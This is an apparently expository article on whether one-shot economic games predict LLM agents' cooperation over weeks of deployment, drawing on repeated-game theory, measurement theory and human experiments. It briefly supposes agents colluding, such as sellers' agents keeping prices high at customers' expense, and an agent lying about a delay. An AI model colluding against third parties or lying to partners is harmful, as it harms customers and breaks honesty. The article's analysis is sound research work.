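# Do One-Shot Economic Games Predict How Language Model Agents Cooperate in Sustained Deployment?

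## The games, the setting they stand for, and what prediction means

Economic games are short interactions with fixed rules and numerical payoffs. Economists and psychologists use them to measure how people weigh their own gain against other people's. Researchers now commonly test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with the same games. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies from 2022 to 2026 that compare LLMs with human players in strategic games. Researchers usually report a cooperation rate, the share of choices in which the model took the cooperative action.

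Suppose a developer has such a rate for a model, from a two-minute test, and must decide whether to let several hundred copies of the model work for weeks among other companies' agents, buying parts or booking freight, for example. It is unclear whether the rate helps with this decision. Public leaderboards offer little other evidence. For *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues searched three popular leaderboards that together track hundreds of tests and found only two entries on settings with several agents. The meaning of the game scores is also unsettled. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) credits Horton, who in 2023 proposed using language models as stand-ins for human subjects, with raising the basic question of what a model's behaviour in an economic game is evidence of.

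### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. Tewolde and colleagues use these payoffs, in points:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2 for each | 0 for player 1, 3 for player 2 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3 for player 1, 0 for player 2 | 1 for each |

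Whatever player 2 does, player 1 earns one point more by defecting, getting 3 instead of 2 if player 2 cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if player 2 defects. The same holds for player 2. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Yet both players would do better if both cooperated, earning 2 each instead of 1. Cooperating lowers a player's own score by one point and raises the other player's by two.

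In the one-shot version, the players meet only once and can't reward or punish each other later, so a player who cares only about points has no reason to cooperate. People often care about other things too, and experimenters usually pay them real money so that generosity costs them something. A language model earns no money. Its points exist only in the prompt, which may also include instructions on how to treat them. Tewolde and colleagues instruct every model to maximise its own total, so a low cooperation rate in their experiments may reflect obedience as much as selfishness.

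The trust game splits the exchange into two steps. *Economic Games* (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021), a guide for researchers, gives an example in which one player, the trustor, has 3 units of money and can keep them or send them to the other player, the trustee. If the trustor sends them, they grow to 12, and the trustee can either share them equally, so that each player gets 6, or keep them all, leaving the trustor with nothing. A trustee who wants only money keeps all 12, and a trustor who foresees this keeps the 3.

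Sending and returning in the trust game measure different things. Sending depends heavily on what the trustor expects the trustee to do. The trustee moves last and doesn't have to predict the trustor's behavior, so returning depends mostly on concern for the trustor. A model could return half every time as trustee and still never send anything as trustor. Studies also use different rules for the trust game. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, the trustee decides without seeing what the trustor did, so sharing cannot be a response to having been trusted.

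In the public goods game, each member of a group receives an endowment and either keeps it or contributes it to a pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all members, including those who contributed nothing. With three players, one point each and a multiplier of 1.5, everyone ends with 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 point if nobody does. If only one player free-rides, that player ends with 2 points and the other two end with 1 each.

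Thielmann and colleagues examine which motives each game's rules let a player express. When a player can exploit a partner without fear of retaliation, a single round can show whether the player has unconditional concern for that partner. If the players choose at the same moment, their guesses about each other also affect their choices. Repeating the game lets players express other motives. They can show conditional cooperation, which means cooperating if, and as long as, others do. They can also show patience by giving up a gain today to keep a relationship that will bring gains later. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma allows neither, so its cooperation rate cannot measure them.

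### From one choice to weeks of work

An LLM agent is a large language model set up to take actions. The developer gives it instructions, some form of memory, and often tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account. Tewolde and colleagues cite work on agents for business decisions, commerce between agents, financial trading, diplomacy and military planning. Developers also build teams of agents. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) mentions MetaGPT and AutoGen, two software frameworks that give each agent a specialised role in a joint task.

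Sustained interaction means many linked decisions among the same agents, with lasting consequences, in a simulation or in the real world. Deployment means using agents with real tools, accounts or people, outside a test that researchers built. A simulated village that runs for a month is sustained interaction without deployment, while an agent that cancels one magazine subscription for its owner is deployed but hardly interacts with anyone. The developer with several hundred copies to release has to consider both.

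Consider an agent that buys parts for a bicycle maker from agents acting for suppliers. It differs from a player in a one-shot game in at least seven ways:

- It deals with the same supplier on Monday and again on Thursday, so a trick on Monday may have a price.
- It has a memory of earlier deals, which may be patchy or wrong.
- It can talk. It can promise, threaten, explain a delay, or lie about one.
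- It can often drop a supplier and find another, and suppliers can drop it. In a laboratory game the experimenter normally assigns the partner.
- Events do not wait for turns. Two buyers may reach for the last pallet of chains at the same moment, each with a partial view of what the other is doing.
- Nobody hands it a payoff table. It has to work out what a late delivery costs, and whether the cause was bad faith or snow.
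- It may simply be bad at the job. An agent that agrees to share scarce stock and then books the same crate twice has let its partner down without ever choosing to defect.

The last item is a competence failure, a bad joint outcome that occurs because an agent was unable to cooperate rather than because it chose not to. Such failures are rare in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating only requires naming an option. In deployment, carrying out the cooperative act may be harder than choosing it.

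Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) made a large part of this argument before LLM agents existed, in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They argued that payoff-table games leave out several features of real dilemmas. Real dilemmas extend over time, and cooperation in them comes in degrees and is a property of a whole course of behaviour rather than of a single act. Each side can also see a little of what the other is starting to do, but nobody sees everything. They illustrated this with two small computer games. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam at each other, and two hits remove a player from the game for a while. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught.

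Leibo and colleagues trained simple agents on both games by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error for reward. They sorted the trained agents into cooperators and defectors, matched them against one another, and wrote the average rewards into a two-by-two table. Both games could produce the table of a prisoner's dilemma. But when the researchers gave the agents larger neural networks, the agents defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Their explanation is that hitting a moving rival with a beam takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting as a pair takes more skill than hunting alone, so the agents used the extra capacity for aggression in Gathering and teamwork in Wolfpack. The result shows that the same change in agents can have opposite effects in two situations with the same payoff table, but it doesn't predict how LLMs will behave, because these agents were tiny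 by present standards and used no language.

### What "predict" can mean

Testing theory distinguishes ecological validity from predictive validity. Ecological validity is how far behaviour in a test resembles behaviour in the settings the test is meant to represent. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts an outcome measured separately. The seven differences above count against the ecological validity of one-shot games, but only a comparison of scores with outcomes can settle their predictive validity. An entrance exam can identify people who will do a job well even if it looks nothing like the job. A lifelike simulation can still forecast badly if, for instance, its agents face easier partners than they will meet in deployment.

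That comparison needs an outcome worth predicting, and cooperation is an awkward choice because, as Tewolde and colleagues warn, cooperation among agents can amount to collusion at everyone else's expense. For example, two sellers' agents can cooperate to keep prices high, which makes their customers pay more. It therefore matters who the researcher includes in the group when measuring cooperation.

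Even with a good outcome in hand, "the game predicts cooperation" can be any of three claims.

**The level carries over.** This would mean that a model that cooperates in 90% of game rounds also cooperates about 90% of the time in deployment. Testing the claim requires a common scale for cooperation, which is hard to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the two moves is defined as cooperation. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues had to count how often an agent fired its beam and choose cut-offs for cooperation and defection, and different cut-offs would have given different rates. The level in deployment also depends on which other agents an agent works with. Copies of one model may treat each other quite differently from how they treat strangers in a mixed population, a group whose agents run on different models.

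Prediction can mean that whichever of two models cooperates more in the game also cooperates more in deployment. This requires only a ranking of the models in each setting, not a common scale.

**The effect of an intervention carries over.** If a new prompt, a round of training or some other change raises a model's game score, it will also raise cooperation in deployment.

Made-up figures for three models show how the ranking can hold while the level fails:

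| Model | Cooperation rate in a one-shot game | Cooperation rate over a month of joint work |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 25% |
| C | 30% | 10% |

The order is the same in both columns, so a developer who wants the most cooperative of the three models can safely pick A on the game score alone. A developer who releases any model that scores at least 80% would also release A, even though it cooperates far less often than that in deployment. The game scores are too high by 50 percentage points for A, 35 for B and 20 for C, so subtracting the same amount from every score would not correct them.

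Game scores can also predict each model's level of cooperation well but rank the models wrongly. Suppose three other models score 72%, 70% and 68% in the game, and 69%, 70% and 71% in deployment. Each game score is within three points of the deployment score, which is close enough for most purposes, but the order is reversed. This is most likely when the models are very similar, which is also when a buyer most wants help telling them apart.

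The claim about interventions does not follow from either of the others. Suppose model C's developer adds a line to the prompt telling it to consider the interests of other players. Its cooperation rate rises from 30% to 90% in the game, but only from 10% to 12% over a month of joint work, perhaps because the line works only where the cooperative option is easy to recognise, or because C's problem at work was always double-booked crates. C now ties with A in the game and trails it by 28 points at work. The ranking that held across the three original models no longer holds with the new prompt.

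The opposite error is also possible. A shared record of who kept which promises might not change a one-shot score, since the players never meet again, but it might greatly improve cooperation between the bicycle maker and its suppliers. Even a strong correlation across models can't show whether an intervention carries over, so a researcher has to make the change and measure cooperation before and after in both settings.

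## What game theory and measurement theory lead one to expect

A player who cares only about its own points always defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If the game repeats, the same player may do best by cooperating in every round. Theory therefore gives a reason to doubt that one-shot scores predict behavior in longer interactions, and it helps identify when they might.

### When a selfish player cooperates

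In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects on a cooperator gets T (temptation), two cooperators each get R (reward), two defectors each get P (punishment), and a cooperator whose partner defects gets S (the sucker's payoff). Tewolde and colleagues use T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0.

Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability δ, so that neither player ever knows which round will be the last. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), which is two rounds if δ is 0.5 and five if δ is 0.8. Suppose also that the partner plays grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects once and then defecting forever. A selfish player can choose between two plans:

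- **Cooperate throughout.** The player earns R in every round, for an expected total of R/(1 − δ).
- **Defect now.** The player earns T once. The partner defects from the next round on, so the player's best reply is to defect as well and earn P each time. The expected total is T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating pays at least as well if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

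δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Defecting later doesn't change the answer, because the player faces the same comparison in every round until somebody defects. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) gives the same threshold in a rescaled form. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 0.5.

| Continuation probability | Expected rounds | Expected points from cooperating | Expected points from defecting |
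|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 40 | 22 |

The sucker's payoff S does not appear in the threshold because the derivation assumes that the player is certain of the partner's strategy. Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead assumes that the player believes the partner plays grim trigger with probability p and defects in every round with probability 1 − p. With the payoffs above, his formula for the threshold reduces to 1/(1 + p). The continuation probability needed for cooperation is therefore 0.5 when p is 1, 0.67 when p is 0.5, and 0.8 when p is 0.25.

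Andres uses the formula to explain why talking helps. A promise makes the player more confident in the partner, and if p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.56. In a one-shot game, a promise makes no difference to a selfish player, who earns more by defecting whatever the partner does. The ability to talk, which most deployed agents have, can therefore change a selfish agent's behaviour over many rounds while leaving its one-shot score at zero.

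### What a score of zero leaves open

A selfish player's one-shot cooperation rate is zero. In a repeated game above the threshold, the same player may cooperate in every round or in none. Tewolde and colleagues point out that permanent defection remains an equilibrium when the game repeats, since nobody gains by cooperating with a partner who will defect regardless. There are also many equilibria between these extremes, because under the folk theorem sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoff that leaves each of them better off than they could guarantee themselves alone. A one-shot rate of zero is therefore compatible with any rate of cooperation in the repeated game.

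The one-shot rate can't narrow this range, because it doesn't measure the patience and trust that a selfish player's cooperation in the repeated game depends on.

A continuation probability above the threshold isn't enough to predict cooperation either. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 laboratory studies and found more cooperation, on average, in treatments that met the threshold, but in some of these very few people cooperated.

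A one-shot cooperation score of 100% also doesn't show how an agent will behave over repeated rounds. It may go on cooperating whatever happens, or it may stop after the first betrayal.

### Two agents over twenty rounds

Suppose one agent, the reciprocator, defects in one-shot games but plays tit for tat in repeated ones, cooperating in the first round and then copying its partner's previous move. Another, the unconditional cooperator, cooperates in every round of every game. Their one-shot cooperation rates are 0% and 100%.

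Each agent now plays 20 rounds with each of ten partners, using the same payoffs. Four partners play tit for tat. Four are opportunists, who defect until the other player has defected once and then cooperate for the rest of the game. The last two always defect.

The difference comes from the opportunists. An opportunist defects against the unconditional cooperator in all 20 rounds and scores 60 points, while the cooperator scores none. Against the reciprocator, the opportunist gains 3 points in round 1, and both players defect in round 2. In round 3 the opportunist cooperates, but the reciprocator defects, copying the opportunist's move from round 2. Both cooperate from round 4 to round 20, and each finishes with 38 points.

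| | Reciprocator | Unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate in a one-shot game | 0% | 100% |
| Own cooperation rate over 20 rounds | 77% | 100% |
| Share of rounds in which both players cooperate | 74% | 40% |
| Own points per partner | 35 | 16 |
| Partner's points | 35.6 | 52 |

The unconditional cooperator still ranks first if the researcher counts only how often each agent itself cooperates. The ranking reverses if the researcher measures the share of rounds in which both sides cooperate, which is closer to what a developer wants from a working relationship. The two players' combined score is also slightly higher with the reciprocator, at 70.6 points against 68.

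The reversal depends on the partners. If tit-for-tat players replaced the four opportunists, both agents would reach mutual cooperation in 80% of rounds. One-shot scores could therefore rank the two agents in the wrong order in one market. In another, the scores could differ widely even though both agents reach mutual cooperation equally often.

The example also assumes that nobody plans around the last round. If selfish players know that round 20 is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. What they do in round 19 then can't affect round 20, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 19 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) contrasts this prediction with experiments in which people cooperate early and stop towards the end, and cooperate more in the early rounds when the game is longer. A reciprocator that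 defected only in round 20 would still reach mutual cooperation in 70% of rounds.

### How quickly the partner can react

In the derivation above, the partner reacts after one round. If the partner instead takes k rounds to notice a defection, the defector collects T for k rounds before the punishment starts, and the condition for cooperating becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the payoffs used here, a delay of five rounds raises the required continuation probability from 0.5 to 0.87.

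The same logic applies to clock time. Suppose that two agents work together for eight hours and the payoffs are points per hour. An agent that cheats from the start gains one extra point per hour until its partner reacts and loses one point per hour after that. If the partner takes four hours to react, the gain and the loss cancel out. If it takes five minutes, the agent gains less than a tenth of a point and loses almost eight. Cheating at the very end also gains little when the partner reacts quickly. A one-shot game is the opposite extreme because the partner never gets to react. Experimenters have tested how reaction speed affects people in games that run in continuous time.

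Software agents can respond within seconds, but only to a defection that they recognise. The bicycle maker's agent may read a late-delivery notice at once without knowing what caused the delay. Such uncertainty can remove the incentive to cooperate altogether. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, analysed a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a continuation probability of 7/8. In each round, a player's move had a one-in-eight chance of changing to its opposite, and the partner couldn't tell a changed move from a deliberate one. In one treatment, cooperating cost 2 units and gave the partner 3. The threshold for those payoffs would be 2/3 without the errors, well below 7/8, but the errors made permanent defection the only equilibrium.

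### Cooperation as a property of a policy

Repeated games still offer a clearly labelled choice in every round. Leibo and colleagues argue that in settings that extend over time, "cooperative" describes a policy, meaning the whole rule by which an agent turns what it observes into actions. Two cooperative policies emerged in Wolfpack, their hunting game. In one, the wolves met first and then hunted together. In the other, a wolf found the prey and waited beside it for its partner. An observer who saw only the waiting might take it for idleness. Similarly, holding back a payment for a day in the bicycle business might be free-riding or a measured response to a supplier who broke a promise.

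Leibo and colleagues use this idea to define a *sequential social dilemma*. They match cooperators against defectors to obtain four rewards, and policies that fall between their cut-offs count as neither. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these rewards, labelled R, P, S and T, satisfy the inequalities that define an ordinary social dilemma, such as R > P and R > S. Each reward summarises a whole course of play.

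In both Gathering and Wolfpack, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more. This conflicts with what the repeated prisoner's dilemma would suggest, since giving more weight to the future makes cooperation easier to sustain in that game. The likely reason in Gathering is that hitting a rival with the beam brings no immediate reward but lets the agent collect more apples later, while the rival is out of the way. Patience favours policies with delayed benefits, and in some settings those policies are aggressive.

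These agents treated each other as part of the environment and didn't reason about how the other would adapt. An LLM agent that can foresee retaliation might behave differently. But the objection to scoring single acts applies however the agents learn, because a one-shot game records one move, and in extended work a cooperative policy and a selfish one can produce the same move.

### Noisy scores and tied scores

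Even if game scores and later behaviour are closely related, a study may fail to detect the relationship. One reason is measurement error. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between the models rather than chance. Unreliable scores weaken the correlation that a researcher observes, which statisticians call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome)

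Suppose that the true correlation between cooperation in a game and cooperation at work is 0.7. The game is easy to run many times, so its reliability is 0.8. The researcher watches each model at work for only one month, with one set of partners, so that outcome's reliability is only 0.45. The square root of 0.8 × 0.45 is 0.6, so the researcher can expect to observe a correlation of 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. Even a perfect true correlation would appear as 0.6. Averaging four comparable months for each model would raise the reliability of the outcome to about 0.77 and the expected correlation to about 0.55.

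A low observed correlation is therefore weak evidence that the game has no predictive value, especially if the study covers few models. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.42 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.8.

Correcting for all the noise would overstate how well the game predicts, though, because a buyer has to rely on the game score as it is, errors included. If the buyer cares about a model's typical behaviour rather than one particular month, the correction should cover only the noise in the outcome, and the relevant correlation is 0.7 × √0.8, or about 0.63. Running the same prompt thousands of times has limited value, because it averages out chance differences between runs but not the effect of any peculiarity in the wording, which is present in every run.

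Tied scores are a separate problem, because a game can't rank models that all score zero, however precisely the researcher measures them. Tewolde and colleagues came close to this, since five of their six models defected in nearly all one-shot games. If five models score exactly zero and the sixth scores 50%, any correlation with a later outcome depends only on how the sixth compares with the average of the other five, so it contains no information about the order of those five.

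Scores that are merely bunched together cause a milder form of the same problem, called restriction of range. Suppose the correlation is 0.7 across a wide variety of models, and a researcher then studies a group whose game scores have only a quarter of the original spread. If the relationship is linear and everything else stays the same, the correlation in that group falls to about 0.24. This is probably common, because developers usually choose among a few leading models with similar training.

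A tied game can still forecast the level correctly, if the models that all defected in it also all defect at work.

### The case for one-shot play

There is also a good argument for using one-shot games. In a repeated game, selfish and generous players may both cooperate in every round if future payoffs matter enough to them, so their choices would not distinguish them. A one-shot game removes the prospect of reward and retaliation. If a stable disposition drives behaviour in both settings, the one-shot game should measure it more cleanly.

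Suppose an agent values each of its partner's points at a fraction *a* of its own. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, cooperating costs the agent 1 point and gives the partner 2, so the agent cooperates in a one-shot game if *a* is at least 0.5. In the repeated game, putting the adjusted payoffs into the earlier formula gives a threshold of (1 − 2*a*)/(2 − *a*). This is 0.5 for a selfish agent, 0.29 for an agent with *a* = 0.25, and zero for an agent with *a* = 0.5. Greater concern for the partner makes cooperation easier in both games. If agents differed only in *a*, and otherwise played the same strategy against the same partners, an agent that cooperated less than another in the repeated game would never cooperate more in the one-shot game.

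In this model, a single payoff table can also miss changes in *a*. Training that raised *a* from 0 to 0.25 would leave the one-shot score at zero, even though the agent would now cooperate in much shorter relationships. A researcher could detect the change by varying the benefit. If the agent still gave up 1 point to cooperate but its partner received 10, any agent with *a* of at least 0.1 would cooperate. A series of such games could locate each language model's *a* more exactly and would also break many of the ties.

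Real agents may differ in foresight, trust and how they respond to betrayal, as well as in their concern for others. The two agents in the 20-round example show how such differences can reverse a ranking. Dreber and colleagues studied in people whether disposition or strategy matters more. Their 278 participants, mostly undergraduates in the Boston area, played the noisy repeated game described above and then a dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. The recipient can't respond, so the giver has no strategic motive, although the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

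Giving in the dictator game correlated with cooperation in the repeated game only in the treatment where permanent defection was the sole equilibrium, and not in the three where self-interest could support cooperation. Across all treatments, a large majority of participants rated their own long-term earnings as a more important reason to cooperate than helping the partner or doing the right thing. Simple altruism could account for the cooperation in the least rewarding treatment, but it predicted more cooperation than occurred where the returns were high.

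If LLM agents resemble these participants, one-shot scores should be most informative about dealings in which cooperation brings the agent no later benefit, such as when a supplier's agent fills the last order before a contract ends or could ship a flawed part that nobody will ever trace. The scores should be least informative about the regular weekly orders earlier in the contract, when even a selfish agent has a reason to behave well.

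## Human experiments from one-shot choices to repeated and real-time games

A laboratory experiment can keep the payoffs of a dilemma fixed and change only how often the players can respond to each other. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, did this with undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz. They open with a case of collusion from the early 1990s, when a computer system let airlines change their fares quickly and watch their rivals' fares. According to the US Department of Justice, this helped the airlines keep prices high, which cost consumers up to $2 billion.

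### One dilemma played three ways

The students played a prisoner's dilemma in periods of 60 seconds, with a new anonymous partner each time. There were three versions:

- **One-shot.** Neither player saw the other's choice until the minute was over, and only the final choices counted.
- **Eight steps.** Players saw each other's choice at the end of each step, and their payoff was the average over the eight steps.
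- **Continuous.** Players could switch at any moment, saw the partner's current choice at once, and earned points throughout.

A full minute of mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points in every version, and a lone cooperator earned nothing. The researchers varied the other two payoffs, T for a lone defector and P for mutual defection. The one-shot version had three sessions of about ten students, and each of the other two versions had four. No student took part in more than one version. The table gives the median share of the minute in which both players cooperated, counting only periods from the thirteenth on, when behaviour had settled.

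| Payoffs | One-shot | Eight steps | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 14, P = 4 | 0% | 75% | 93.1% |
| T = 18, P = 4 | 0% | 50% | 89.0% |
| T = 14, P = 8 | 0% | 0% | 90.5% |
| T = 18, P = 8 | 0% | 0% | 81.1% |
| All | 0% | 25% | 89.3% |

The averages are less extreme than the medians, at nearly 80% in the continuous version and about 30% in the eight-step version, but they show the same pattern. A forecast of cooperation in continuous play based on the one-shot rate would have been too low by most of the scale. The experiment can't show whether the most cooperative students in one version would also have been the most cooperative in another, because different students played each. Even if the same students had played every version, the one-shot scores would have done little to distinguish them, since nearly everybody defected.

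The table also shows that a one-shot test can be badly misleading about the effect of an intervention. Lowering P from 8 to 4 while T stays at 14 makes mutual defection less rewarding. Median cooperation stays at zero in the one-shot version and barely changes in the continuous one, but it rises from zero to 75% in the eight-step version.

The one-shot rate also varies between experiments. These students had already met a dozen partners by the thirteenth period, and people who play only once are often more generous. Capraro, Jagfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges*, ran a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with online workers in the United States, and 33% of the control group cooperated. The payoffs were equivalent to T = 15 and P = 5 on Friedman and Oprea's scale, well within the range in the table. The participants and stakes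 also differed, so practice may explain only part of the gap.

### Reaction speed

The students in the continuous version knew when each minute would end. Under standard theory, selfish players who know when a game will end should never cooperate. Yet the median pair was cooperating within five seconds and continued until the last few seconds. When one player defected, the other usually followed in about 0.6 seconds. Most early defections were brief. The defector returned to cooperating first in 82% of cases, and the partner did so first in another 16%.

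Friedman and Oprea explain this by comparing two mistakes. Let τ be a player's reaction time, as a fraction of the period. Suppose a player plans to cooperate to the very end unless the partner defects, and the partner does defect first. With perfect timing, the player would have defected just before the partner and collected T instead of 10 for a moment. The player has missed that gain, and has also earned nothing instead of P while reacting. The total loss is

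(T + P − 10) × τ.

With T = 18 and P = 4, the loss is 12τ points. People took about a hundredth of the minute to react, so the loss is 0.12 points, or less than one cent at the rate the students were paid. In the eight-step version, a player has to wait an eighth of the period to respond, so the same mistake loses the player 1.5 points.

When players can react quickly, defecting too early loses more than defecting too late. A player who defects half a minute before the partner would have loses almost 3 points in the continuous version, because both players then spend most of that half minute in mutual defection. Waiting is therefore close to the best plan whatever the partner intends. If players don't mind giving up a fraction of a cent, cooperation can last almost to the end.

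From this reasoning, and some strong assumptions about which strategies people use, Friedman and Oprea derived a formula for the median share of time in mutual cooperation:

1 − √2 × T × τ / (10 − P).

They admit that the game has many other equilibria and that they chose this family partly because it resembled what the students had done. So they tested the formula on new data. In three further sessions, with T = 18 and P = 4, the same students played minutes divided into 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 and 60 steps. The formula gives these forecasts:

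| Steps per minute | Predicted mutual cooperation |
|---|---|
| 2 or 4 | 0% |
| 8 | 47% |
| 15 | 72% |
| 30 | 86% |
| 60 | 93% |

Cooperation did not develop in games with two or four steps. It rose as the steps became shorter, stayed close to the forecasts, and approached the continuous level with one-second steps. Since each student played at every speed, differences between people can't account for the rise. The formula forecasts the level of cooperation from the payoffs and reaction time alone, with no term for the players' generosity. The one-shot scores could not forecast that level.

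### Endings and practice

In games with separate rounds, people partly behave as the theory about known endings predicts. Friedman and Oprea describe experiments with ten-round games in which most people cooperated early, cooperation began to break down around the fifth round, and few still cooperated after the eighth. An earlier experiment by Dal Bó found more cooperation in short games with a random ending than in games of fixed length.

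Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, found the opposite when people could react almost instantly. Their 240 participants, mostly students at the University of Bologna, each played 23 games, each with a different partner, and could switch their choice about six times a second. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point per second, and mutual defection earned nothing. When only one player defected, the defector gained 2 points per second and the cooperator lost 2. Some games lasted exactly 60 or exactly 20 seconds, and others ended at random times but had the same expected lengths.

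| | Known ending, median (mean) | Random ending, median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 84.0% (65.5%) | 84.8% (66.9%) |
| 20 seconds | 79.2% (63.3%) | 47.0% (52.3%) |

These figures are each person's share of time spent cooperating across all 23 games, so they aren't directly comparable with the Santa Cruz results. From the thirteenth game on, the median in the 60-second games with a known ending was 91%, close to what Friedman and Oprea found with different students and payoffs.

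In the long games, the type of ending made no detectable difference. In the short games, random endings lowered cooperation, which Bigoni and colleagues attribute to how people learn. Somebody who always defects gains 2 points per second until the partner reacts. In the 20-second games with a known ending, this took about 1.4 seconds, so the defector earned roughly 2.8 points, compared with 20 for each player in a pair that cooperated throughout. The difference was obvious, and people soon stopped defecting. With random endings, some games were over before the partner could respond effectively. Averaged over games of every length, the expected gain from always defecting against a conditional cooperator was 0.48 points per second, up from 0.14 with a known ending. That is still less than the 1 point per second from mutual cooperation, but this was harder to see from individual games. By the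 last five games, strategies that defect from the start made up an estimated 15% of play in the short games with random endings, and between 1% and 7% in the other groups.

To test whether variation in length alone explained the lower cooperation, the researchers had another group play games of the same lengths as the short random ones but announced each length beforehand. Cooperation averaged 57.1%, compared with 52.3% in the random games and 63.3% in the fixed 20-second games. Not knowing the length therefore reduced cooperation somewhat, separately from any effect of the variation in length.

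Pairs also learned to cooperate for longer in the 60-second games with a known ending. Those that had reached mutual cooperation abandoned it for good an average of 17.7 seconds before the end in the first six games, but only 7.1 seconds before the end in the last five. In games with separate rounds, people usually learn to defect earlier. Measuring only the first few games would therefore show cooperation breaking down earlier than it does among experienced players in real-time play, but later in round-by-round play.

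Players in both real-time experiments could see each other's choices perfectly. Bigoni and colleagues warn that fast reactions may help much less, or not at all, when players can't see clearly what the other side has done.

An hour or two of practice is also short compared with a working relationship. Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient Cooperators Stabilize Long-Run Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had people play on successive weekdays for several weeks. Over the first days, players began defecting in earlier rounds, as they do in shorter experiments, but then this shift stopped. The researchers attributed this to a sizeable minority who kept cooperating until their partner defected, even though it cost them money. A test on the first day would have missed the decline in cooperation, and one that ended after a few days would have wrongly suggested that it would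 continue. This is probably the closest laboratory parallel to agents that work together for weeks, although the players still chose between two labelled options with known payoffs.

### Differences between people

If some people keep cooperating under pressure for weeks, a short test that identifies them would be useful. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) give some reason to hope for one. In *Humans Display a "Cooperative Phenotype"*, they found that people who pay to help others in one game tend to do so in other games, and again when tested later. They call this general and fairly stable willingness the cooperative phenotype. It was not correlated with willingness to punish people who break norms or with a dislike of competition. The lack of correlation with punishment matters for longer games, where cooperation often depends on someone responding to a defection.

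The correlation does not appear in every pair of games. Blanco and co-authors, whose work Dreber and colleagues review, found no link between giving in a dictator game and contributions to a one-shot public goods game, but they did find one between giving and second-mover choices in a sequential prisoner's dilemma. According to Capraro and colleagues, earlier research suggests that people who give in the dictator game typically also cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but many who cooperate give nothing as dictators. People can cooperate because they hope the other player will too, and this motive is absent from the dictator game because the recipient makes no choice.

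Predicting cooperation in repeated games from one-shot choices is harder. Dreber and colleagues found a link between dictator-game giving and cooperation in the repeated game only in the treatment where permanent defection was the sole equilibrium. In that treatment, the estimated cooperation rate was about 16 percentage points higher among people who gave something than among people who gave nothing. In the three treatments where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the estimated difference was about 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

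This fits the theory, since selfish people also cooperate where cooperation pays. The strategies people used fit it too. Those who gave nothing in the dictator game were more likely than givers to defect in every round when cooperation didn't pay, but if anything slightly less likely when it did, though the latter difference was only borderline significant. Presumably some of them had worked out that they would earn less by always defecting.

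The evidence for this pattern is limited. The 16-point estimate comes from 72 people in three sessions, and the relationship is weaker when the researchers measure giving by the amount given instead of whether a person gave at all. The 4-point estimate has a 95% interval from about −6 to 14 points, so a moderate link in the cooperative treatments is still possible. The difference between the two sets of treatments is significant only after the researchers control for characteristics such as age, gender and field of study. The first round of each repeated game is a cleaner test because a player can't yet respond to what the partner has done. Without controls for personal characteristics, giving had no significant relation to first-round cooperation in either set of treatments.

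In earlier experiments that Dreber and colleagues review, economics students cooperated less than other students in one-shot dilemmas and in dilemmas of fixed length, but more in two studies of games with no fixed end. Ranking the two groups by their one-shot cooperation would therefore have given the wrong order for the open-ended games. The likely explanation is that economics students are quicker to see that defecting serves their interest in a one-shot game and cooperating serves it in an open-ended one. However, when Dreber and colleagues added noise to the repeated game, they found some evidence that economics students cooperated less there too.

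### Carrying an effect from one game to another

Capraro and colleagues asked some participants, before they made their choice, what they or their society considered the morally right thing to do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the question raised cooperation from 33% to 48%. In another experiment, 172 people played two dictator games in a row, and some were asked the question, but only before the first game. In the second game, those people gave away 25.5% of their money, compared with 18.0% for the rest. The researchers also found that the effect could carry over from one type of game to the other.

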